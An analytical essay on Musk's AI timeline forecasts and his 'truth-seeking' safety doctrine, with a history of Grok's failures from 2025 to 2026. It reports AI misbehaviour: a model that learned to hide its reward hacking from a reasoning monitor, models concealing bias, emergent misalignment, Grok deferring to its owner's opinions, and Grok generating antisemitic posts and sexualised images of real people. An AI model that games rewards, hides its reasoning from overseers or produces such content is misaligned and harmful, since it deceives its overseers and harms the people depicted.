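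Musk told Rogan in #2281 that he "always thought AI was going to be way smarter than humans" and that events were now proving him right. He expected AI "smarter than the smartest human by maybe next year or a couple years", meaning 2026 or 2027. He expected AI smarter than all humans combined around 2029 or 2030. In The Spectator, Reilly called this a "staggering statement" because it meant an intelligence beyond human comprehension within five years.

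Musk had been making such forecasts since at least July 2020, when he told Maureen Dowd of the New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. In May 2022 he wrote that he would be surprised if there was no AGI by 2029. When he announced xAI in July 2023, he predicted superintelligence in five or six years.

Musk's dates became much more aggressive in March 2024, partly because of Rogan. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had told Rogan on the podcast that AI would match any person by 2029, and called that estimate conservative. FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* reported that Musk responded to the clip by writing that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year" and smarter than all humans combined by 2029 (Sportskeeda has the full post). A month later he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's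 sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially for products he is trying to sell, citing self-driving Teslas, flights to Mars by 2024 and the late Cybertruck.

| Date of forecast | AI passes one person | AI passes all people combined |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | By July 2025 | No date |
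| May 2022 | AGI by 2029 | No date |
| July 2023 | Superintelligence in 2028 or 2029 | No date |
| March 2024 | 2025 | 2029 |
| April 2024 | End of 2025 | By 2029 |
| October 2024 | Late 2025 to late 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| February 2025 (#2281) | 2026 or 2027 | 2029 or 2030 |
| January 2026 | End of 2026 or 2027 | 2030 or 2031 |

The last row combines two sources. Fortune (2026) quoted Musk saying he was "confident" that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. The other dates are less reliable because they come from Summify, a machine-made summary of an undated interview that was probably his appearance at Davos that month. If they are right, both of his dates slipped by one to two years in the 22 months after March 2024.

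The milestones also changed. In Riyadh the test was whether AI could "do anything that any human can do", which is far harder than being smarter than a person in some respect. According to a 2026 profile of Musk, published alongside the repost of #2223, he predicted AGI for 2029 or 2030, when digital computing power might exceed that of all human brains' higher functions. In that profile, "AGI" coincides with the later milestone. But in October 2025 he had given Grok 5, xAI's next major model, a 10% chance of reaching AGI. xAI had still not released the model in November 2026.

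In #2223, Musk gave Rogan a much slower schedule for AI than he had given investors in Riyadh about a week before. When Rogan asked how far off the loss of jobs to AI and robots was, Musk guessed "15, 20 years". He also expected humanoid robots to outnumber people within 20 years. In Riyadh he had predicted that AI would be able to do anything a person could within one or two years.

Part of the gap is reasonable, because an AI model can spread in a day but somebody has to manufacture each robot. Earlier in #2223, Musk had explained how long it takes to "move atoms" when a company builds a factory. But his answer also covered a time when "the computer can do everything better than you can", which his Riyadh forecast put more than a decade sooner. That earlier date would have mattered to office workers worried about their jobs.

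### The forecasts against AI in December 2026

Three of Musk's forecasts are clearly due, and as general claims about intelligence they were wrong. AI was not vastly smarter than people in July 2025, when the best systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but some of the students still beat them. By the end of 2025 AI had overtaken the best young programmers, at least in competition. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the world's top university programming contest and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder (2025), in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. But no AI could do most jobs as well as a competent person, let alone be smarter than everyone.

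The forecast in #2281 did much better, because of mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which a foundation had offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved the same without the force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. The same month brought an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had defeated mathematicians since 1859. OpenAI also released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (November 2026) called the two big open problems in optimization, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

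If being smarter than the smartest human means solving problems that no human could, AI managed it in 2026, the earlier of Musk's two dates. One objection is that it took a crowd. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, as Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* That comes to

10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours,

or 440 years of work for someone who puts in 2,000 hours a year. Musk had told Rogan in 2020 that SpaceX could build a rocket though no single employee could, so perhaps the fair comparison is with the whole community of mathematicians. But that community had been working on these problems for far longer than 440 person-years. In this field AI passes the harder test as well.

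Mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can check a proof, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and find out which ones work. Most jobs have no similar way to check results. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

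OpenAI's own figures show how uneven its agents' abilities were. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that delivers models to users. OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem a few weeks earlier, but the company still couldn't rely on them for ordinary tasks that would take a person an afternoon. Musk's Riyadh forecast, that AI would do anything any human can do by October 2026 at the latest, was wrong.

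AI can also outperform people at open-ended work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight AI research tasks that had no single right answer. Opus 5.5's choice of experiments made it 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each task. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so the comparison measured judgement, not the ability to do the whole job.

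The latest date in Musk's forecast in #2281 is 2027, so he may still be right in the broader sense, though that would take very fast progress on ordinary work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, an estimate he had shortened largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Kurzweil's date of 2029, which Musk thought too late, falls between the two. Musk's misses also look small beside those of his critics. In 2017, most of the researchers in Toby Walsh's survey thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away.

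The forecast about all humans combined is still open, and it will be hard to score. In Riyadh Musk said AI was getting ten times better each year and would need about three years to go from matching any one person to matching everybody. Ten times a year for three years is a factor of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. To match eight billion people at the end, AI would have to do the work of

8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 8,000,000

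people at the start. That isn't absurd, because a company can run a great many copies of a model at once. But the sum counts intelligence as if it were labour. Eight million copies of a capable engineer could write a lot of software, and they might all get stuck on the same problem.

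## October 2025 and truth-seeking as a safety principle

Musk gave Rogan odds and dates in #2223 and #2281 but said little about how to make a good outcome more likely. He addressed that question in episode #2404, released on 31 October 2025. He said the most important thing for safety was for an AI to be "maximally truth seeking", meaning that nobody should force it to believe falsehoods. Later he added that it should be curious, have good values and love humanity. An AI could have any one of these qualities without the others, and most of the problems with his argument come from treating them as inseparable.

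The fullest record of the conversation is Speak's *#2404*, a machine transcript by the company that also transcribed #2223. It renders "woke mind virus" as "work ai virus" and ChatGPT as "Chargebee T". These errors are easy to correct, but the transcript also has "worth" where Musk evidently said "worse than", which garbles his claim about misgendering and nuclear war. Musk made his main points several times in different words, so his argument is clear despite the errors.

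### Control, values and a phone call to Google

AI came up about an hour in, when Musk predicted that within five or six years phones would have no apps or operating systems and would generate whatever their owners wanted to see. Rogan then raised what he called everybody's big concern, that a superintelligence would become sentient and someone would control it. Musk didn't think "anyone's ultimately gonna have control over digital superintelligence", any more than chimpanzees have control over humans. But he thought the values its builders gave it would still matter.

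Musk cited Google's Gemini as an example of an AI forced to produce a falsehood. It had drawn the American founders as a group of diverse women. He said that the model knew this was untrue, but that its makers had also taught it that every picture must be diverse. He said telling an AI to believe a lie "can drive AI crazy".

Rogan, who said he was very ignorant about how AI is made, asked how the bias got in. Musk's explanation was broadly accurate. He blamed both the internet text that models learn from, which he thought was full of the "woke mind virus", and the human tutors who rate the models' answers. If tutors reward diverse pictures and punish others, the model will make every picture diverse. Musk said he had called Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI work, to ask why Gemini was lying about history. By Musk's account, Hassabis replied that another team at Google had altered the model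 after his own team built it. Musk called Hassabis a friend who means well. If the story is accurate, a large company lost track of what its own product had learned, which can happen without an "extinctionist" on the staff.

More than an hour later, after predicting that AI would take over desk jobs, Musk told Rogan that the "Terminator scenario" was "not 0%", and that this was why he kept calling for truth-seeking AI. He recommended the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks as a picture of a good future. In these books, AIs called Minds run a rich society and look after people, who live pleasantly and don't need to work, but the Minds make most of the important decisions. The future Musk recommended still includes the loss of control he had warned about in 2018.

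### An all-powerful AI told that diversity matters most

Musk asked Rogan to imagine that a company had taught an AI that diversity matters most, and that the AI then became omnipotent. If everyone must be diverse, Musk said, there can be no straight white men, so the AI would execute him and Rogan. He also repeated the misgendering example from episode #2281.

The thought experiment depends on what "diversity" means. Ecologists and social scientists often measure it as the chance that two people picked at random come from different groups. If the groups make up shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the population, that chance is

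D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

In a population of 100 people, with 70 in one group and 10 in each of three others, D is 1 − (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.48. Cutting the largest group to 10 makes the four groups equal and raises D to 0.75. Eliminating that group leaves three equal groups and a D of only about 0.67. An AI that took this goal literally would therefore keep some of the majority, though it might kill 60 of the 70. It could also reach 0.75 without hurting anyone, by helping the smaller groups grow to 70 each.

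Musk's version, in which the AI eliminates the whole group, makes sense only if "diverse" is a label that some individuals have and others lack. Gemini's pictures gave him some reason to think a model could learn the word that way. With either meaning, the AI has a misspecified goal of the kind he described in 2023.

Truth-seeking wouldn't correct such a goal. "Diversity is the most important thing" is a value, and an AI could hold it while knowing who signed the Declaration of Independence. Accurate beliefs would only make the AI more effective at carrying out the massacre. Musk's demand for "good values", which is separate from his demand for truth, would give human life the weight it lacks here.

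### "Twenty plus years" and the decision to compete

Two hours and forty minutes into episode #2404, Rogan asked how people would find meaning if they no longer had to work. Musk said he didn't know, then explained his own history with AI. He said he had argued for "twenty plus years" for slowing it down and avoiding a "crazy AI race". He then came to see that he could be either a spectator or a participant, and that only a participant could try to influence the direction of AI, which he was trying to do with Grok.

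Musk's known public warnings about AI began in 2014, about 11 years before October 2025, and his calls for a slowdown came later. He may well have been thinking about AI for 20 years by the time of the interview, since he has often said that as a student in the 1990s he counted it among the things most likely to shape humanity's future.

The choice between spectator and participant also leaves out that he had funded safety research and lobbied governors, which was neither watching nor building AI. His entry in 2023 was not his first into the race he said he wanted to avoid, since he had helped found OpenAI in 2015. He had previously called for a regulator to deal with that race, but he didn't propose one for AI in #2404.

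Rogan asked how this would work if Grok had to compete with AIs "captured" by ideologies. Musk thought one truth-seeking AI would be enough. He expected people to compare it with the others and ask why those were racist and sexist, which would embarrass their makers into improving them. He said other social networks had become more truthful in the same way after he bought Twitter.

Embarrassment can get visible faults fixed. But Musk also told Rogan that the biases were still there and that AI now "mostly knows to hide things". This worry is reasonable, and it counts against his own remedy. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI read a model's written reasoning and caught it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised it for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning the plan. Public pressure to look fair could similarly teach a model to conceal its bias.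 A safe AI also does little to protect people from someone else's dangerous one, unless the safe one is more powerful.

### Exchange rates between lives

Musk's main evidence for Grok was a test of how different AIs weigh human lives. He told Rogan that Grok was the only one that weighed them equally, and that ChatGPT treated a white man from Germany as 20 times less valuable than a Black man from Nigeria. When he repeated the claim more than an hour later, he compared a white man with a Black woman and named no countries.

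He had probably merged two pieces of research. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Center for AI Safety, compared how AI models valued lives by country and religion. The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium (2025) used a similar method on newer models to compare lives by race and sex, and published the results on 24 October, a week before the episode.

Mazeika and colleagues started by describing two states of the world and asking the model which it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". In one example, option A saves an OpenAI model from permanent deletion and option B saves a child from a terminal illness. They asked most questions ten times. They swapped the order of the options because a model without a preference often picks the same letter every time.

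They then gave every outcome a score, or utility, that best explained all the choices together. Each score has an average μ and some random variation σ, and the chance that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

The function Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as x's average rises further above the other.

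To compare groups, the researchers varied the number of people, N, and found that the scores closely followed a logarithmic curve:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Here b is the score for one person from the group, and a shows how much the score rises as the number grows. An exchange rate is the ratio at which two groups get the same score. If they share the same a, then N people from group X are worth M people from group Y when

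N / M = e^((b_Y − b_X) / a).

By this measure GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, valued 1 Japanese life as much as about 10 American lives, and 1 atheist life as much as about 10 Christian lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The widely quoted ratio of 20 to 1 was between Nigerians and Americans. Germans ranked a little above Americans, so the ratio Musk gave for Germany and Nigeria was somewhat too high even by this test.

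Arctotherium's results for race and sex were just as uneven, with one exception.

| Model | Groups compared | Approximate exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | White and Black | 8 to 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | White and South Asian | 18 to 1 |
| GPT-5 | White and non-white | 20 to 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Men and women | 4.35 to 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Men and women | 1.5 to 1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | Racial groups; men and women | Close to 1 to 1 |

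Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave results on race close to GPT-5's, so the pattern wasn't limited to one company or to San Francisco. Statement's *Are AI models racist?* reported a ratio of 1.01 to 1 between some racial groups for Grok 4 Fast.

Musk therefore described the result for Grok correctly, at least for that version. But the research doesn't support his claim later in the episode that every AI except Grok was saying straight white men should die. Ranking one person's life above another's isn't the same as calling for anyone's death. Most models ranked US immigration enforcement agents far below everyone else, but none gave even those agents' deaths a positive score.

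### Objections to the exchange rates

The formula is a reason to distrust the large ratios. Suppose the scores for one person from each of two groups differ by 0.3. If a is 1, the exchange rate is e^0.3, or about 1.35 to 1. If a is 0.1, the same gap gives e^3, or about 20 to 1. A small a means the model's choices barely respond to the number of people saved, so a ratio of 20 could come from a strong bias between groups, or from a mild bias combined with this weak response to numbers. People often respond weakly to numbers too, and will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

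The results also depend heavily on the wording of the question. A model may read the phrase "observations about the state of the world" as introducing two pieces of news. Someone might be happier to hear that doctors in a poor country had saved ten terminally ill patients, because it is more surprising, and still refuse to rank the patients. One critic reran the experiment with a question that made clear the model was choosing between the two outcomes, and GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker.

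Other changes had a similar effect. When another research team gave GPT-4o a neutral option, it consistently chose to treat lives as equal regardless of nationality. A researcher on the original paper said that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. This matters for safety because an AI with real power over who lives would presumably reason first, although one built for speed might not.

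Arctotherium's results for immigrants show how much the label affects the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other immigration category and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, though both labels describe the same people. The model was probably responding to how sympathetic each phrase sounds in its training text, and "white men" may have scored badly for the same reason.

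Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated some of these criticisms. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors and changed the labels of the options, and GPT-4o's preferences stayed very similar. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled were circular, meaning that the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. These checks show that the answers aren't random, but they mostly compare a model's whole list of preferences, so they could miss a large change in one exchange rate.

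The paper does support one of Musk's suspicions. When asked directly, GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's. He took this kind of mismatch as a sign that a bias remained in the model. But the considered answer and the snap judgement could also come from different processes, with neither being the model's "real" view.

Independent tests of Grok's result are scarce. Arctotherium published a follow-up on political affiliation in November 2025, but the same person ran both tests, so it isn't an independent replication. The original paper included Grok 2 but gives life exchange rates only for GPT-4o. Dan Hendrycks, one of its authors, has advised xAI on safety since 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers a newer version, Grok 4.3, and asks the model for a brief reason before each choice. It ranks famous people, companies and countries by asking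 questions such as whose growing influence the model would welcome, so it doesn't test whether Grok still weighs ordinary lives equally.

Even a perfect score would be weaker evidence than Musk wanted. An exchange rate is a ratio, so an AI that valued no one would also treat all groups equally. Equal worth is also a moral principle rather than a fact that an AI could discover by studying people more accurately. If xAI trained Grok to respect that principle, as Arctotherium believed, the result came from the values xAI chose. Truth-seeking might have helped indirectly if it taught the model to ignore loaded words and look at who they refer to.

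### From TruthGPT to a curious AI

The argument from curiosity was more than two years old by episode #2404. In April 2023, Musk told Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, that he would build "TruthGPT". He said an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, because they are an interesting part of it.

He made this the founding doctrine of xAI that July. The company's stated goal was to understand the true nature of the universe, and on the day he announced it, Musk explained how this related to safety in a live audio discussion on Twitter. He preferred a "maximally curious" AI to one with a programmed moral code, and thought it would favour humanity because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. He sensibly objected that somebody would have to decide whose morality to program. He also worried that a model trained to be good might flip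 into the opposite.

Musk gave Rogan a very similar version in 2025. He said Mars has the tallest mountain and the biggest ravine but is still "a bunch of red rocks", with no animals or people. He then returned to chimpanzees, saying that humans could annihilate every chimp and gorilla but instead try to preserve their habitats. He thought that in a good scenario AI would do the same for people and also care about their happiness.

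In 2018 Musk had used chimpanzees to make nearly the opposite point, telling Rogan that people don't think about them much. Their history fits the 2018 remark better. Perhaps a million or more lived wild in Africa in 1900, and fewer than 350,000 do today. Most of the people who cleared their forests had nothing against them and just wanted the land. Musk acknowledged some "encroachment", but that is the main danger for a species in the chimpanzees' position.

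### Whether a curious AI would keep people

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how one follows from the other. Musk's argument has a similar gap if it relies on truth alone. "People are more interesting than rocks" may be true, but it gives an AI no reason to protect people unless the AI also has the goal of preserving interesting things.

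Curiosity supplies the missing motive. This makes the doctrine better than its critics sometimes allow, because it assumes only that a machine's makers can give it curiosity, not that a clever machine will be kind. But curiosity is a desire for information, and people's lives would matter only as a source of it.

AI researchers have built simple forms of curiosity, and their experience is a warning. A common method rewards a program when it fails to predict what it will see next. If s is what happens and ŝ is the prediction, the reward is the squared size of the error,

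r = ‖ŝ − s‖².

This drives a program to explore, since familiar places become predictable and stop earning it reward. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put such a program in a maze with a television whose channels it could change at random. The television never became predictable, so it distracted the program from exploring the maze. A human would have found the random channels dull, but the program's reward counted them as interesting. Its designers never intended that, so the goal was misspecified.

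Another problem with the formula is that the reward shrinks as predictions improve, so a superintelligence that learned to predict people very well would lose interest in them. A better definition of curiosity could reward understanding rather than surprise, but there would still be less left to understand each year.

A curious AI might also need very few people. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen adults is usually accurate to within about 3 percentage points, and asking everyone else would only remove the remaining uncertainty. An AI that wanted to understand human beings could similarly learn most of what there is to know from a modest number of people, perhaps kept in conditions they would hate. Scientific interest in chimpanzees led American laboratories to infect them with hepatitis for decades, and the US government ended its support for research on them only in 2015. The blogger Scott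 Alexander made a similar criticism of xAI's plan in July 2023.

Musk's best reply is that an AI would learn much less from a few captives than from a civilisation. Cities, languages and scientific discoveries come from billions of people acting freely, and an AI that interfered would spoil what it was studying. But wanting to see what people will do next gives an AI no reason to spare them wars and famines.

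Musk came close to this objection at the end of #2404, when he and Rogan discussed whether the world is a computer simulation. He said SpaceX runs thousands or even millions of simulations of a rocket and ignores those in which everything goes right, because its engineers need to study the failures. He concluded that if somebody is simulating this world, they will shut it down when it becomes boring, so "you must keep it interesting". By that reasoning, an AI that kept humanity around out of interest might prefer human disasters to peaceful years.

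Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct a bad form of curiosity. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. Some philosophers disagree, holding that moral truths exist and that a fully rational being would act on them. If they are right, a truth-seeking AI might work out that killing people is wrong and stop wanting to, and Musk's doctrine is much stronger than it looks. But people often know that something is wrong and do it anyway, so it would be reckless to stake everyone's survival on an AI behaving differently.

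### The case against training an AI to lie

Musk's warning about forcing falsehoods on an AI is the strongest part of his doctrine, and it doesn't depend on the AI being curious. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, he illustrated it with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The crew's superiors order HAL to take the crew to a monolith and keep it secret from them, and in Musk's reading HAL resolves the conflict by deciding to deliver them dead. In episode #2404 he similarly blamed "a logical inconsistency that makes AIs go insane".

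HAL's problem could also arise in a real model. A model trained to assert something that conflicts with the rest of its knowledge may learn to say one thing while representing another internally. Its overseers then can't rely on its answers, including those about what it is doing. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues argued for treating truthfulness as a standard in its own right, partly because it is easier to agree on than a full list of human values.

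Experiments since then give this argument some support. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained open models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as misleading and harmful medical answers. Up to 40% of the models' replies to unrelated questions were then misaligned, a much higher rate than Betley and colleagues had found earlier in models trained on insecure code.

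However, falsehood alone may not make a model hostile. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users said they needed the code to teach a security class. That model didn't turn hostile. The apparent intention behind the answers seems to matter, and a company that trains a model to draw diverse crowds isn't obviously teaching it to harm anyone. No experiment has shown that errors like Gemini's lead to hostility towards people.

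Models can also absorb false beliefs without going "insane". Stewart Slocum and colleagues reported in *Believe It or Not* (2025) that they could implant false facts by training models on invented documents, and that the models often used these facts much as they used real knowledge. The method worked poorly for claims that contradicted basic facts about the world. Those implanted beliefs were fragile, and the model represented them differently from real knowledge. Musk's example of the American founders may be closer to this kind of claim, since so much else a model has read depends on who they were.

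The evidence therefore favours AI that tells people the truth, whereas Musk mostly asked for AI that seeks it. A detective who seeks the truth may still lie to suspects. Accurate beliefs are useful for nearly any goal, so seeking the truth would serve a hostile AI as well as a friendly one. Honesty towards overseers, by contrast, would help people catch a hostile AI. It would also rule out training a chatbot to repeat its owner's opinions when the evidence is against them, whatever the owner's politics.

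## How Grok and xAI have measured up, 2025 to 2026

By the time Musk recommended truth-seeking AI to Rogan in October 2025, xAI had twice blamed Grok's political answers on unauthorised changes and had apologised for a day on which Grok praised Hitler. These failures involved a few sentences in Grok's system prompt, so they were easy to correct.

### How a few sentences change a chatbot's politics

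A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation, usually where the user can't see it. It gives the model a name, lists its tools and sets rules for its behavior. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological bias in language models, reproduces the prompt xAI used for Grok 4. Much of it is mundane, such as which subscriptions include which model. But one line lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a certain format on a political question and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

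Changing the prompt leaves the model's parameters alone. A model works out how likely each reply is, given all the text that comes before it:

P(reply | system prompt, conversation).

A new prompt therefore changes the odds for every user at once. An employee can write one in a minute, while retraining a model takes weeks or months.

An instruction changes a model's replies most when the model has no strong tendency either way. Suppose an instruction makes the odds of some reply eight times higher. If the reply had a 1 in 2 chance before, it now has an 8 in 9 chance. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance, it still has less than a 1 in 100 chance. Few prompts would make Grok say Paris is in Germany, but on many political questions its possible replies are closer to evenly likely.

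A phrase like "politically incorrect" in a model's instructions may also lead it to express other opinions held by people who use the phrase, because the model has learned from its training text which opinions tend to go together. "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts," Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

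The first scandal came in February 2025, five days before episode #2281, when users found that Grok 3's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and made the change without asking. xAI removed the instruction.

### "White genocide" in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast's account on X asked Grok about the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok's reply also discussed "white genocide" in South Africa, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) described. It did the same in many unrelated conversations for several hours. The claim of such a genocide is false, but Musk had accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for" one, SpaceDaily reported. When a user asked Grok why it kept raising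 the subject, it answered that its creators had instructed it to.

A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is usually poor evidence, but xAI confirmed most of Grok's. Somebody had changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, California time, to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the person had bypassed its review process. xAI didn't name the person.

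That week Grok also questioned how many Jews the Nazis had killed. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI hadn't said whether the same change was responsible.

xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. This last step was a real improvement, since few AI companies publish theirs, and outsiders could now compare one version with the next.

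### Sixteen hours in July

In June 2025, Grok wrote in reply to a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail", said Grok was repeating the legacy media and promised to work on it. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Two days later, Grok's published prompt included a new instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

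xAI made another update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. Over the next 16 hours Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In the apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" and said the fault was independent of the language model. The update had made Grok draw on other users' posts, including extremist ones, and had added instructions such as "You tell it like it is", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI froze Grok's account on X, removed the faulty code and reorganised the system around it. It also deleted the line about politically incorrect claims.

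Musk gave a different explanation in posts that Maginative reproduced. He said it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler, and that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The two accounts are compatible, since the instructions set off the behaviour but the model could produce it only because it had learned such material in training.

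Musk proposed to fix the problem with a new model trained on more carefully selected data. The Decoder pointed out that xAI disclosed little about Grok's training data or how it shaped the model's behaviour. Moving the correction from the prompt, which outsiders could see, into the data would therefore hide it from them.

The episode fits poorly with Musk's warning to Rogan three months later that AI goes wrong when its makers force it to believe lies. Grok's known instructions were to be blunt, to match the tone of the conversation and not to worry about giving offence. None required it to say anything false. Musk had warned Rogan about this kind of failure in 2023, when he said that harmless-sounding instructions could have terrible results.

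### Searching for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. Two days later Simon Willison, an independent software developer who tests AI models, asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok 4 shows some of its working, so he could watch it search X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Hamas and Gaza before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, described this as the result of his first attempt. The Decoder reported similar searches on immigration and abortion.

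Willison found no instruction in the prompt to do this. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own because it had the information that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI soon gave nearly the same explanation, then instructed Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

"It's extraordinary," Willison told the Associated Press, whose story The Journal ran as *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. This behavior is also more worrying than the incident in May, because it didn't require a rogue employee. A model that defers to the company behind it can adopt the owner's politics without being told to, and people might not have noticed if the searches had been hidden.

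The problem recurred in another form three weeks after episode #2404. Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and ranked him among the greatest minds in history. Musk said people had manipulated the chatbot with "adversarial prompting". Some users had asked leading questions, but others had only asked for a comparison.

### Sexualised images in January 2026

At the end of 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated from a sample that Grok had made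 about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children.

Musk again blamed users. He said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" sometimes has unexpected results, and that xAI fixes such bugs immediately. Hacking may explain some of the worst images, but it can't explain most of them, because users typically made their requests in a plain sentence in public view and Grok complied.

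X first responded by limiting image-making on the platform to paying subscribers. In mid-January it extended the restrictions to subscribers as well, and said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that the new limits applied to Grok's public replies but not to its assistant on X, and that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear on 15 January.

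By then Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), was investigating whether X had broken its duty to protect people from illegal content. California also opened an investigation. The British government hurried to bring into force a ban on creating intimate images of people without their consent, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act applied to AI chatbots only in limited ways.

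These gaps in the law are a problem for the rule Musk described to Rogan in November 2024, that Grok should carry out any legal request. An AI that follows this rule would carry out harmful requests that the law has not yet banned, and Musk himself had complained in 2018 that rules come too late.

### Which way Grok leans

Respondents in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall thought that xAI's models leaned further left than those of any company except OpenAI. Other tests gave different results, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Some evaluations put Grok with the left-leaning majority of models, another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight, and a comparison of nine models found it the most ideologically expressive.

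Part of the disagreement may come from the questions, and part from xAI's repeated changes to Grok. The New York Times measured these changes in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025) by asking Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its published system prompt. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, wrote the questions. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A new prompt can evidently move some answers in the direction the company wants while others move the opposite way.

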